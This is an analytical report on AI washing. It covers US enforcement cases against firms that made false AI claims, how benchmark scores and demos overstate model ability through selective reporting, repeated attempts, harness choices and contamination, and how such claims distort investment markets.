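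The FTC settled its case against Air AI in March 2026, nominally for $18 million. The company's operators have to pay only $50,000, a fifth of what a single customer may have lost, because they could not afford the rest. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* notes that the reduction depends on the operators' sworn statements about their finances. The order also bans them from selling business opportunities, which may hurt them more than the payment.

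The FTC could seek a money judgment partly because it had accused Air AI of breaking its rules on telemarketing and business opportunities. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to recover money in court does not authorise this. It is therefore harder for the FTC to recover money from a seller whose false claims about AI don't break a more specific rule.

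Cox Media Group, a large media and marketing company, and two smaller firms sold "Active Listening", a service that supposedly used AI to pick out relevant conversations from household devices and target advertisements at the speakers. Many people already feared that companies could do this. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. They agreed to pay $930,000, of which Cox owes $880,000, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

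Small businesses paid for a surveillance system that did not exist, and anyone who believed the marketing would have overestimated how closely advertisers could listen to people at home. The FTC also said that the service would have been illegal without proper consent if it had worked as advertised.

### iLearningEngines: a failed lawsuit and an indictment

iLearningEngines, based in Maryland, sold training and business-automation software. According to a shareholders' complaint, it began describing its platform as AI-powered in 2020, ten years after its founding. It joined the Nasdaq stock exchange in April 2024 by merging with a company set up for that purpose, and took the ticker symbol AILE. Its market value peaked at $1.5 billion, as Carrier Management reported.

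In August 2024 the short seller Hindenburg Research published a report calling the company's revenue and expenses "largely fake". The shares fell by more than 53%, according to one investor's suit described in Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Company Investor Drops Revenue Accounting Suit* (2026). The company put executives on leave, investigated, and told investors not to rely on its recent accounts. It filed for bankruptcy that December and went into liquidation in March 2025.

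Shareholders had already sued, alleging that iLearningEngines manufactured revenue through "round-trip" transactions with Experion, a company it called its technology partner. Law360's *Walker v. Chidambaran. et al* dates the first report of the case to October 2024. In a round trip, a company sends money to a supposed customer, who sends it back as payment for a product. The accounts then show a sale that was paid for with the company's own money.

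On 20 March 2026 Judge Deborah Chasanow dismissed the suit. Cole Schotz's *AI Biz Brass, Accounting Firm Shake 'Fake Revenue' Suit* sets out several independent reasons:

- The investors had not identified a false statement about revenue. They had assumed, "without adequate explanation", that the transactions with Experion had no economic substance.
- They had shown that iLearningEngines and Experion shared staff, but not that one controlled or significantly influenced the other.
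- Their evidence of scienter was less convincing than an innocent explanation. Saying that senior executives must have known was not enough.
- They had not shown that the alleged fraud caused their losses. Hindenburg's report carried a disclaimer about its own accuracy, so the judge did not accept it as a disclosure of the truth, and the later announcements contained nothing new.
- They could not trace their shares to the registration documents they were challenging.

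Four weeks later, on 17 April, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of iLearningEngines' former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) describes the allegations. The company reported about $421 million in revenue for 2023, and prosecutors say at least 90% of it was fabricated. They say many of the customers were shell companies belonging to employees, friends and relatives, and that money from investors and lenders went to them and came back as revenue. After Hindenburg's report, prosecutors say, the defendants gave lenders false information and arranged more of these circular payments.

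The civil judge and the prosecutors were working with different evidence, so their conclusions can differ without contradicting each other. US law normally stops investors from demanding a company's documents until their complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. The investors asked Judge Chasanow to lift this bar in part, but she refused, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that defended the outside directors. The investors therefore had to describe the fraud in detail without seeing the bank records that would reveal it. Prosecutors can use a grand jury to subpoena such records before they charge anyone.

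The judge and the grand jury also decided different questions. Judge Chasanow ruled that the investors' complaint was inadequate, but she did not rule that the revenue was real. The grand jury found probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial, and would normally have heard only from the prosecution. Some of the investors' difficulties would not arise in a criminal case, since prosecutors do not have to trace anyone's shares. Prosecutors must still prove their accusations against Chidambaran and Naqvi, and the indictment did not charge the other people the investors had sued.

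The timing was unlucky for the investors. Miller & Chevalier (2026), which defended Chidambaran, announced that the judge had dismissed their claims "with prejudice", so they cannot simply file them again. Another shareholder dropped a separate suit without prejudice in early April, about two weeks before the indictment became public, which left him free to refile.

The US attorney said "the truly artificial part of the defendants' story" was iLearningEngines' customers and revenue. Debevoise points out that the charges concern conventional accounting fraud. The charges don't show whether the software could do what the company claimed. The reported $421 million in sales and more than 1,000 business customers could still have misled an analyst who took them as proof that the software worked.

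### Enforcement in 2026 and outside the courts

The SEC is bringing fewer enforcement actions overall. It reported 348 in the year to September 2026, and $343 million in civil penalties (SEC, 2026). WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) gives 583 actions for 2024 and 456 for 2025, so the total has fallen by 40% in two years.

AI may be an exception to the decline. The SEC reaffirmed its commitment to pursuing AI washing in its fiscal 2025 results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that the enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters in October 2026 that the SEC was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that his lawyers are looking for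 at least two kinds of fraud: scams that use AI to fool people on social media, and companies' failure to disclose their use of AI properly.

*Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit against two shell entities that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people through WhatsApp groups. The operators impersonated advisers at well-known financial firms and offered AI trading signals that never existed. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about AI from a case this crude, except that the word attracts money.

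Large technology companies appear more often before the advertising industry's self-regulator, the National Advertising Division. Like the FTC, it reviews whether advertisers have evidence for their claims, but it cannot impose fines. It can only recommend changes and refer companies that refuse to the authorities. Two of its 2025 cases concerned claims about real products. In April it recommended that Apple modify or drop the phrase "Available Now" for its Apple Intelligence features, some of which were not yet available. In June it criticised Microsoft's claim that up to 75% of users of its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. The underlying study measured how productive people felt, which the division considered a poor basis for a claim about actual productivity.

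European consumer law can reach further, because an authority does not need to find a false statement. In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority opened a case against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek over concerns that it had not warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. Under EU rules, leaving out information, even unintentionally, is misleading if an average consumer needs it to make an informed decision and would probably decide differently without it.

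By contrast, under *Macquarie*, a company that stays completely silent does not violate Rule 10b-5(b). The FTC, like the Italian regulator, can treat an omission as deceptive without showing intent. Italy closed the DeepSeek case about six months later, after the company made binding commitments to improve its warnings. It imposed no fine and did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law.

### Do the penalties deter?

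In the simplest economic model, a founder lies if the gain is larger than the probability of being caught multiplied by the amount the founder would lose if caught. The model assumes that the founder cares only about money, is indifferent between a certain loss of $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $1 million, and keeps the gain if nobody finds out.

An imaginary founder lies deliberately and, if caught, pays about $109,000, the same as GenesisAI's founder. If the lie brings him $50,000 personally, he profits on average as long as the chance of detection is below about 46%. If he benefits from the whole $5.3 million, even certain detection would not deter him. For most founders the gain lies somewhere in between, since they draw salaries from the money they raise and may get a real business out of it.

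Nobody knows the probability of detection. If it were one in twenty, penalties would have to total $1 million to offset a gain of $50,000. Prison makes a large difference. Suppose a founder would pay $2 million to avoid a sentence like the year and a day that Kubient's chief executive received. At the same odds, the risk of prison has an expected cost to him of $100,000, which is enough to deter the $50,000 lie but not a lie that lets him sell $3 million of his own shares.

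The calculation leaves out legal fees, investor lawsuits and reputational damage, so it understates the total losses. It also assumes a fixed chance of detection. If that chance has fallen in proportion to the SEC's total caseload since 2024, payments would have to be about two-thirds higher to have the same deterrent effect. But WilmerHale warn against taking lower enforcement numbers to mean lower risk, and the SEC's stated interest in AI makes a proportional fall less likely. Settlements this small probably do little to deter a founder who expects to raise millions, but the threat of prosecution may be a substantial deterrent.

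### What a forecaster can learn from the cases

Enforcement cases are useful evidence about particular claims. For example, a forecaster who had counted Delphia as a firm with working predictive AI should stop counting it. But the cases cannot show how common false claims are.

The number of cases depends on how many firms make false claims and on what share of those firms regulators charge. Suppose 10,000 firms make capability claims and regulators charge 30 of them, all correctly. If regulators charge one in ten of the firms that made false claims, 3% of all the firms made them. If regulators charge only one in a hundred, 30% did. The charging rate is unknown, so the number of cases can't be used to work out how common false claims are. A rise in cases could likewise result from more false claims or more investigators.

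A case becomes public only if somebody notices the falsehood and reports it, and the agency chooses to pursue it and finds enough evidence. According to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026), the SEC closed 1,095 matters without action in fiscal 2025 and filed 303 standalone cases. The closed matters concerned every kind of securities violation, and closing one does not clear the company, but the comparison gives some idea of how much investigation never produces a public finding.

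Most of the AI cases ended in settlements, which establish less than a trial would. Companies settle partly to avoid legal costs, and the FTC can issue an administrative complaint when it has only "reason to believe" that someone has broken the law. The details of these cases therefore call for some caution, though the regulators were not necessarily wrong.

Most of the firms in the sample are also small and sell applications. Small firms may lie more because they are desperate for money, or regulators may find them easier to beat. None of the US charges described here accuses a developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, of claiming an ability its model lacked. This is only weak evidence that such developers are honest, because they may just be more careful, or their claims may be harder to disprove.

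The law also applies to frontier developers. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* notes that the FTC Act covers claims about AI capability, including those in system cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model. But a regulator would need different evidence to catch a misleading test score than to expose a hidden call centre. It would have to know which questions the developer used, how many attempts the model had, and which results the developer left out.

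## How benchmark scores and demonstrations overstate ability

A benchmark is a standard test used to compare AI models. Developers publish dozens of benchmark scores when they launch a frontier model, and they run many of the tests themselves. These scores can be accurate and still make the model seem more capable than it is. The developer may have tested many versions and published only the best result, or given the model more attempts and computing power than most customers will pay for. The training data may also have included the test questions. Demonstration videos can mislead in a similar way, because viewers don't see the failed takes.

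These practices are fraud only if the firm knowingly or recklessly deceives someone about a material fact. The invoice-reading firm might do this by advertising only the best of its twelve scores.

### The best of 27 versions

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model. Their scores will still differ by chance, because each test uses a limited number of questions or votes. The standard deviation measures the typical size of this random error. A single version is as likely to score too high as too low. But if the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 27 scores more than a standard deviation too high, and the best score is on average about two standard deviations above the truth. This average inflation grows quickly at first and then slowly, from 0.6 standard deviations for two versions to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty.

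Chatbot Arena is a website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their games. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons. From a sample collected between January and March 2025, it concluded that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google had tested ten. It found none from academic laboratories. Developers could choose which version to release, and the scores of the others stayed private.

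To measure how much scores vary by chance, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. With that much error, the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average.

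LMArena, which runs the site, answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores differed by no more than statistical noise. That is true, but a developer exploits that noise by picking the highest score. LMArena's better argument is that the advantage shrinks as users keep voting after a model's release. It estimated that choosing from 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that new votes would eventually erase the gain. The 11-point estimate is consistent with a standard deviation of about five points, which is plausible for that many votes.

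LMArena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores much further, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. The objection is sound, since the simulated gain is just the assumed spread multiplied by a number that depends on how many versions are tested. Singh and colleagues also give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another, and the same assumptions cannot produce both figures.

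Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. LMArena approves of developers using the site to find their best model. That is reasonable if the winner is also better at other tasks, but it may only be better at pleasing the site's voters.

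More votes also don't help if the tested model is not the one customers get. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick model reached second place, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. The likely reason, according to the news story *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

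Many of the researchers behind the study work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Equal access would make the contest fairer, but it would not make the winning scores more accurate. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena had not addressed this point in its first replies, and added that the hidden scores would have helped the public judge how good each company was at building models. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

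### More attempts, more computing power, better settings

A developer can also select among several attempts by one model. The research institute Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on the 48 problems that then made up the hardest tier. The model solved six problems each time, but not the same six. Counting every problem it solved at least once raises its score from 13% to 17%. The gains from repeated attempts eventually level off. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported that 32 runs of GPT-5 on the wider set had solved only one problem that no other run had solved.

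The higher figure exaggerates ability when the user can't recognise a correct answer. A programmer can try five pieces of code and keep the one that works, but a patient who gets five different diagnoses from a chatbot can't tell which is right, even if one of them probably is.

Scores rarely show how much the computing power cost. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered seven correctly for $36. ProofCouncil, a system built on top of Astra, answered nine for $1,888. The two extra answers cost more than $900 each, a price that a pharmaceutical company might pay but that a student could not afford.

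A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long sessions.

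OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score and explained the harness in a footnote. According to another note, scores were "the maximum at any effort", the best result from any setting for how long the model thinks. Reporting the maximum made little difference with OpenAI's preferred harness, where all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so a reader who saw only the maximum would know little about the lower-effort settings.

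The lower score can be misleading. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already complained that the standard harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. Retaining that reasoning raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's own products also retain it, so the standard score understated what their customers could expect. ARC Prize now reports both results, one from the standard harness for fair comparison between companies and one showing what a model can do with the support its developer designed for it.

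### Questions the model has seen before

A test measures memory instead of skill if the answers were in the training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, including discussions of old tests. It can also be deliberate. Thais mentions that the Chinese company Baidu cheated on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet to exaggerate its performance in marketing.

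OpenAI's cybersecurity results for Astra show how much contamination might inflate a score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI acknowledged that models might have seen information about these older flaws, so it built a second version from flaws less than about three months old, on which Astra scored 39%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit.

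The older test also understated how much the models had improved. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5% on it, so Astra's score was only about 1.3 times as high. On the recent flaws, Sol scored 5.5%, a seventh of Astra's score. A contaminated or overly easy test can therefore exaggerate each model's ability while understating the progress between models.

Training a model on questions similar to those in a test can also raise its score. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Singh and colleagues point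 out that ArenaHard's results usually match the live leaderboard closely. That match might weaken for a model trained specifically on Arena questions, so the size of the effect on the leaderboard is unknown.

FrontierMath has often drawn suspicion because OpenAI paid for it. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but a held-out set, and admitted that it had not made this relationship clear enough. Access is not evidence of cheating, and Epoch AI's later comparisons found no clear sign of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the ordinary problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions it lacked. In the hardest tier, the model solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI had not seen and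 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few held-out problems, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage.

### Demonstrations without the failures

A demonstration tests a system on a single task, which the developer chooses. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition Labs released videos of Devin, a coding system it called "the first AI software engineer". The videos showed Devin finding and fixing an error in its own code. Cognition also reported that Devin solved 13.86% of the real software problems in a benchmark without help. Gergely, in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs*, noted that this was about one problem in seven, while news reports said the system was ready to do a programmer's job.

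A system with that success rate can easily supply impressive videos. If it tries ten typical problems, it has a 78% chance of solving at least one, and with twenty, the chance is 95%. A viewer who sees one success cannot tell whether the system succeeds one time in seven or nearly always. Nothing suggests that Cognition discarded footage of failures, and it deserves credit for publishing the 13.86% figure, which was much more informative than the videos. The figure was also an excellent result for its time, since the previous best system had solved 1.96% unaided.

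Editing a video makes a system look faster. OpenAI announced Astra with clips of the model using a computer, and noted in a footnote that the clips were edited excerpts and the times given were for the full runs. Human help is harder for viewers to detect, and a demonstration that relies on it shows what the person and the model can do together. Nate's engineers allegedly stood by to make sure investors' test purchases went through. An expert can also improve a model's results by giving it hints, with no intent to deceive.

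Mathematical proofs differ from other demonstrations because a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) call the achievement "insanely impressive" but also report how many problems were attempted, which most announcements leave out. OpenAI had set the model about 4,000 problems. It produced results on roughly 9% of them, and by OpenAI's count 63% of those were full solutions, which is about 6% of the total. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders cannot check how much guidance the model had on the rest.

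The 372 results are enough to show that AI can do original mathematics. To predict whether the model will solve the next problem, a forecaster also needs the 4,000 figure and needs to know how hard the problems were. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, and allowed each model $300 per problem with no human help. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

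### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

When OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath, but that o3 could get "over 25%" in internal tests with "aggressive test-time compute settings", which use a lot of computing power on each question. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch AI published its own results on 18 April and put the model's score at about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

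OpenAI probably tested a version of o3 with more computing power than the one it released, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. Epoch AI said that its test settings probably differed from OpenAI's and that it used an updated set of problems. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each difference contributed to the gap in scores.

OpenAI's December results did include a lower score, which matched what Epoch AI later found. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, remarked that the announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each had two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. He did not know what the higher scores meant. They might have come from extra computing power, from tools, or from taking the most common of many answers, but he was fairly sure that the public could not get such results from the models.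 Chen's remark about computing power did qualify the 25% score, but a casual listener would have remembered only the score.

The test also had errors in 42% of its problems, which Epoch AI addressed in a new version released in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. If some of the old reference answers were wrong, the old test may have marked correct solutions as failures, so the 10% might have been a little low.

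By September 2026 the dispute over o3 was mainly of historical interest. Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI, reported that AI had solved every problem in the tier at least once and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. People who marked o3 down from 25% to 10% were right about the product on sale, but any who then dismissed AI's progress in mathematics as hype made a far bigger mistake than those who had believed the 25%.

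### One right answer and sixteen in a row

A saturated benchmark shows what models can do at their best. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how dependable they are on easy questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, ran 18 models six times on every question. From the results, they calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

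The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On the sixteen-answer standard they averaged 86%. The difference was much larger for weaker models:

| Model | Right on one try | At least one right answer in sixteen | All sixteen right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

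Google could truthfully advertise any of the three figures for Flash-Lite, as long as it explained what the figure measured. A buyer who saw only the middle column would think the three models were almost equally good.

If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The top models do much better than that because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. The clearest case is GPT-6.2 Astra, which nearly always gets a given question right or nearly always gets it wrong, so allowing it four tries instead of one raises its score by only 0.1 percentage points. Other models are more erratic, and across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes answered correctly.

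Consistent mistakes are easier to work around once they are found, but they are hard to predict. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although the models rarely failed the other three. About three-quarters of all wrong answers came from misreading images, and longer thinking helped much less with images than with text.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a test panel had got it wrong. They disclosed this selection, which makes models look worse, the opposite of the usual effect of selective reporting. However, most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the researchers had not chosen the questions to defeat those particular models.

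The exam also doesn't show that people are more dependable. Human testers were not asked for sixteen right answers in a row, and without calculators or other tools they got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the top models' score on a single try. Even that score is inflated, because the researchers had dropped every question that fewer than three of four testers could solve. On the full set of candidate questions, some of which were flawed, the testers scored 80.3%.

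How much the difference between a model's best and typical performance matters depends on how hard it is to find mistakes. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a model fail a hundred times and keep the one proof that works, so the model's best performance is the useful figure. But if a bookkeeping firm handles 1,000 invoices a day and its software reads 97% of them correctly, about 30 will be wrong, and without some warning sign a clerk would have to check all 1,000 to find them.

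## How false claims distort investment

Investors often can't tell which AI claims are false, and they may have little time to find out before a deal closes. Judging a model and the data behind it takes specialists. According to a commentary in Fortune, private equity firms have an incentive to accept ambitious claims with less scrutiny than usual because they are competing for a small number of deals. Investors who can't check a particular firm can protect themselves by offering every firm less, which reduces the funding honest firms receive.

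### How honest firms leave the market

Suppose investors are considering 100 start-ups that all say they have working AI. Those that do are worth 100 each, and the rest are worth nothing. Investors know how many there are of each kind but cannot tell them apart, so they offer every firm the average value. If 70 have working AI, the offer is 70. The honest founders accept because they could get only 60 by licensing their software instead. Investors break even on average, so the honest firms bear the whole cost of the deception. Each loses 30, which is the credibility discount, and the 2,100 they lose together goes to the 30 false firms.

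If only 59 firms are real, the offer falls to 59 and every real founder turns it down. Investors then know that any firm still for sale is false, so they offer nothing, and 59 good firms go without funding. This is Akerlof's market for lemons in its most abrupt form. A real market would probably shrink more gradually, because firms need different amounts. Those with the best alternatives would leave first, which would lower the average and drive out the next firms.

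A real firm can get more than the average price by doing something that a false firm wouldn't profit from copying. The economist Michael Spence described this in 1973 for job applicants, whose qualifications can impress employers simply because weaker candidates find them harder to get. Suppose an auditor offers the start-ups a test for a fee of 10. Real firms always pass, and investors will pay 100 for any firm that does, so a real firm keeps 90. A false firm with a one-in-twenty chance of passing would pay 10 for an expected return of 5, so it doesn't take the test.

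This works only while a false firm's chance of passing is below 10%. Above that, false firms buy the test too, and a pass is no longer worth 100. Raising the fee to 30 would deter any false firm with less than a 30% chance, but real firms would then keep only 70, which is what they got without a test when 70 of the 100 firms were real. So an expensive test that is easy to cheat benefits only the auditor. Real firms also have little reason to pay for a test when fraud is rare. If 95 of the 100 were real, they could sell for 95 without one.

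A firm making false claims can produce most of what start-ups show investors about as easily as an honest one can. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing* argues that generative AI has made this worse, since it can write a convincing technical account of a product that doesn't exist. Investors' own trials can also fail to expose false claims. Nate's alleged "VIP" list gave an app with almost no automation an excellent chance of passing.

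### Talk and substance in China

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, looked for these effects in the share prices of about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025. They left out banks and information technology firms to study companies in other industries that were using AI to improve their image.

The study measured talk by counting how often 142 AI-related terms appeared in each company's reports and investor presentations. A vision-language model then compared the charts with the text beside them and scored them for exaggeration. A chart with specific details, such as a model's accuracy, scored near 0, while a stock picture beside grand promises scored near 1, which doubled the firm's talk score. The model's scores correlated well (0.81) with human ratings of 500 documents.

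Wen and Guo measured substance by combining three figures: the share of a firm's new patents that were for inventions rather than minor designs, its spending on software and other intangible assets relative to revenue, and the share of its wage bill that went to technical research staff. They labelled a firm as washing in a given quarter if its talk was in the top 30% of its industry and its substance over the next four quarters was in the bottom half.

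In the seven days around an earnings announcement, a company whose talk was one standard deviation higher had a return about 1.3 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the market's movement. Wen and Guo write that gains lasted three to six months, but their published results on short-term gains cover only those seven days. Over 180 days, talk alone made no clear difference, while one standard deviation more substance was associated with a return more than 4 points higher. Among the companies Wen and Guo labelled as washing, each extra standard deviation of talk was associated with a return about 7 points lower.

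Institutions that made frequent trades bought more shares as a company talked more about AI, and bought even more if the company was AI washing. Long-term investors, such as social security funds and the larger mutual funds, reduced their stakes in washing companies as the talk increased. Wen and Guo say these funds spotted the problem partly by visiting company sites. This is plausible because a site visit is hard to fake, but they publish no figures from their test of it.

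### Deception or early investment?

The study's "AI washing" label can apply to companies that said nothing false. It would cover a company that announces an AI project in 2022 and starts paying for it in 2024. It might also cover a manufacturer that rents good AI from a supplier, because the manufacturer would have no patents or research staff as evidence of its AI use. The three measures of substance are also mostly not specific to AI, so they would rise if a carmaker hired battery chemists.

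About 12.4% of the quarterly observations met the definition of washing. This figure does not estimate how common deception is, because 15% (30% of 50%) would meet the definition by chance if talk and substance were unrelated.

Timing is a more serious problem for the price reversal. The label depends on what a company does in the four quarters after it talks about AI, and the 180-day return is measured within the same year. Suppose a firm honestly plans an AI project and then loses its largest customer. Its shares fall, it cuts research, and the study counts the fall as investors punishing an AI washer. Investors also couldn't have used the label to avoid the loss, because the label didn't exist until the year was over.

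Some evidence does point to opportunism. Wen and Guo report that the companies they labelled as AI washing had also been unusually keen on blockchain and the metaverse in 2017–2021, but showed no sign of a business in either afterwards. A firm that is merely early with its investments would be unlikely to have that history.

Their companion paper, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing*, compares a similar label with official findings. It labels 10,972 of 88,412 quarterly observations as washing, while China's securities regulator had confirmed violations in 1,247. The regulator surely misses some cases, but most of the observations labeled as washing have no official finding behind them. Outside evidence, such as patent filings, job advertisements and computing purchases, made the paper's detector more accurate. This fits the theory of costly signals, but the result is partly circular because the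 labels were created by first picking out companies with low AI investment.

### The American evidence

In *AI Washing* (2025), Boyuan Li used an AI-specific measure of substance, the share of a company's jobs that involved AI according to employees' CVs. The study covers 721 American companies from 2016 to 2024, again excluding the technology industry. To measure talk, Li took executives' prepared remarks on quarterly earnings calls and had ChatGPT keep only what concerned current AI projects inside the company, so a firm that openly rented its AI would not count as an empty talker.

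Companies that talked more about AI than others did employ more AI staff. But when a company started to talk about AI more than it had before, its AI workforce did not grow over the next two years. Wen and Guo found the same pattern over one year. Investors can therefore learn something from comparing how much companies talk about AI, though perhaps only because large, rich firms both talk and hire more. A sudden increase in one company's talk is now a poor guide to its hiring, although such increases did predict hiring before 2019.

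As in China, share prices rose in the days around an earnings call with a lot of talk about AI. The penalty for empty talk came later than in China and was statistically significant only after 270 and 360 days. *Speculation in the Age of AI*, a conference paper that also compares earnings calls with companies' actual AI efforts, found overvaluation in the first three quarters, a similar delay. Li's definition of empty talk, like Wen and Guo's label, depends on the following four quarters, so it has the same timing problem. In a later conference poster, Li calls the evidence of AI washing "suggestive", which seems right.

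The best evidence of motive comes from chief executives' pay. After ChatGPT's release, chief executives whose wealth depended most on the share price increased their talk about AI by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those whose wealth depended on it least. There was no clear difference between the two groups' companies in their AI workforces.

Funds that specialize in AI were more likely to hold companies with many AI staff, and they showed almost no extra interest in companies that talked about AI without hiring for it. Other funds reacted less strongly. The lemons model assumes that no buyer can tell good firms from bad, but some buyers in these markets apparently could.

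### Did honest firms lose the money?

A company gains capital from an inflated share price when it sells new shares. Most other trading only moves money between investors. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing* cites research by Anand and colleagues (2025) showing that firms inflated their AI claims most just before they issued shares. An honest firm loses capital to these sales only if the buyers would otherwise have invested in it. Li warns that AI washing can misallocate capital, but does not measure how much.

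Wen and Guo come closest to measuring the damage. When an industry's average level of AI talk rose by one unit, its invention patent applications were about 12% lower the next year and about 15% lower the year after. But one unit is a very large change for a whole industry, and Wen and Guo measured patent applications rather than capital. The cause could also run the other way, since companies in industries that are running out of ideas may talk more about AI.

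The evidence on start-ups is thinner. Nisli argues that the AI label has become "a pricing mechanism", so that a start-up's valuation rises as it exaggerates, but gives no data. An often-repeated figure comes from MMC Ventures, a London investment firm that examined 2,830 European start-ups known as AI companies. According to TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* (2019), MMC found no evidence of AI in 40% of them. Outsiders may have applied some of the labels, since MMC's David Kelnar spoke of companies that people "assume and think" are AI companies, so the figure doesn't show how many start-ups made false claims. MMC reached its conclusion by reading websites and product documents, which any investor could have done.

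Showing that Nate diverted capital from honest firms would require knowing what its investors would have funded instead. If the two funds that put in $4 million each were choosing between Nate and a rival with working software, the rival lost that money, but if they would otherwise have backed a restaurant chain, their investment in Nate increased the total going into AI. Nobody has published evidence of what Nate's investors would have done, so Podolsky's claim about diverted capital is plausible but unproven.

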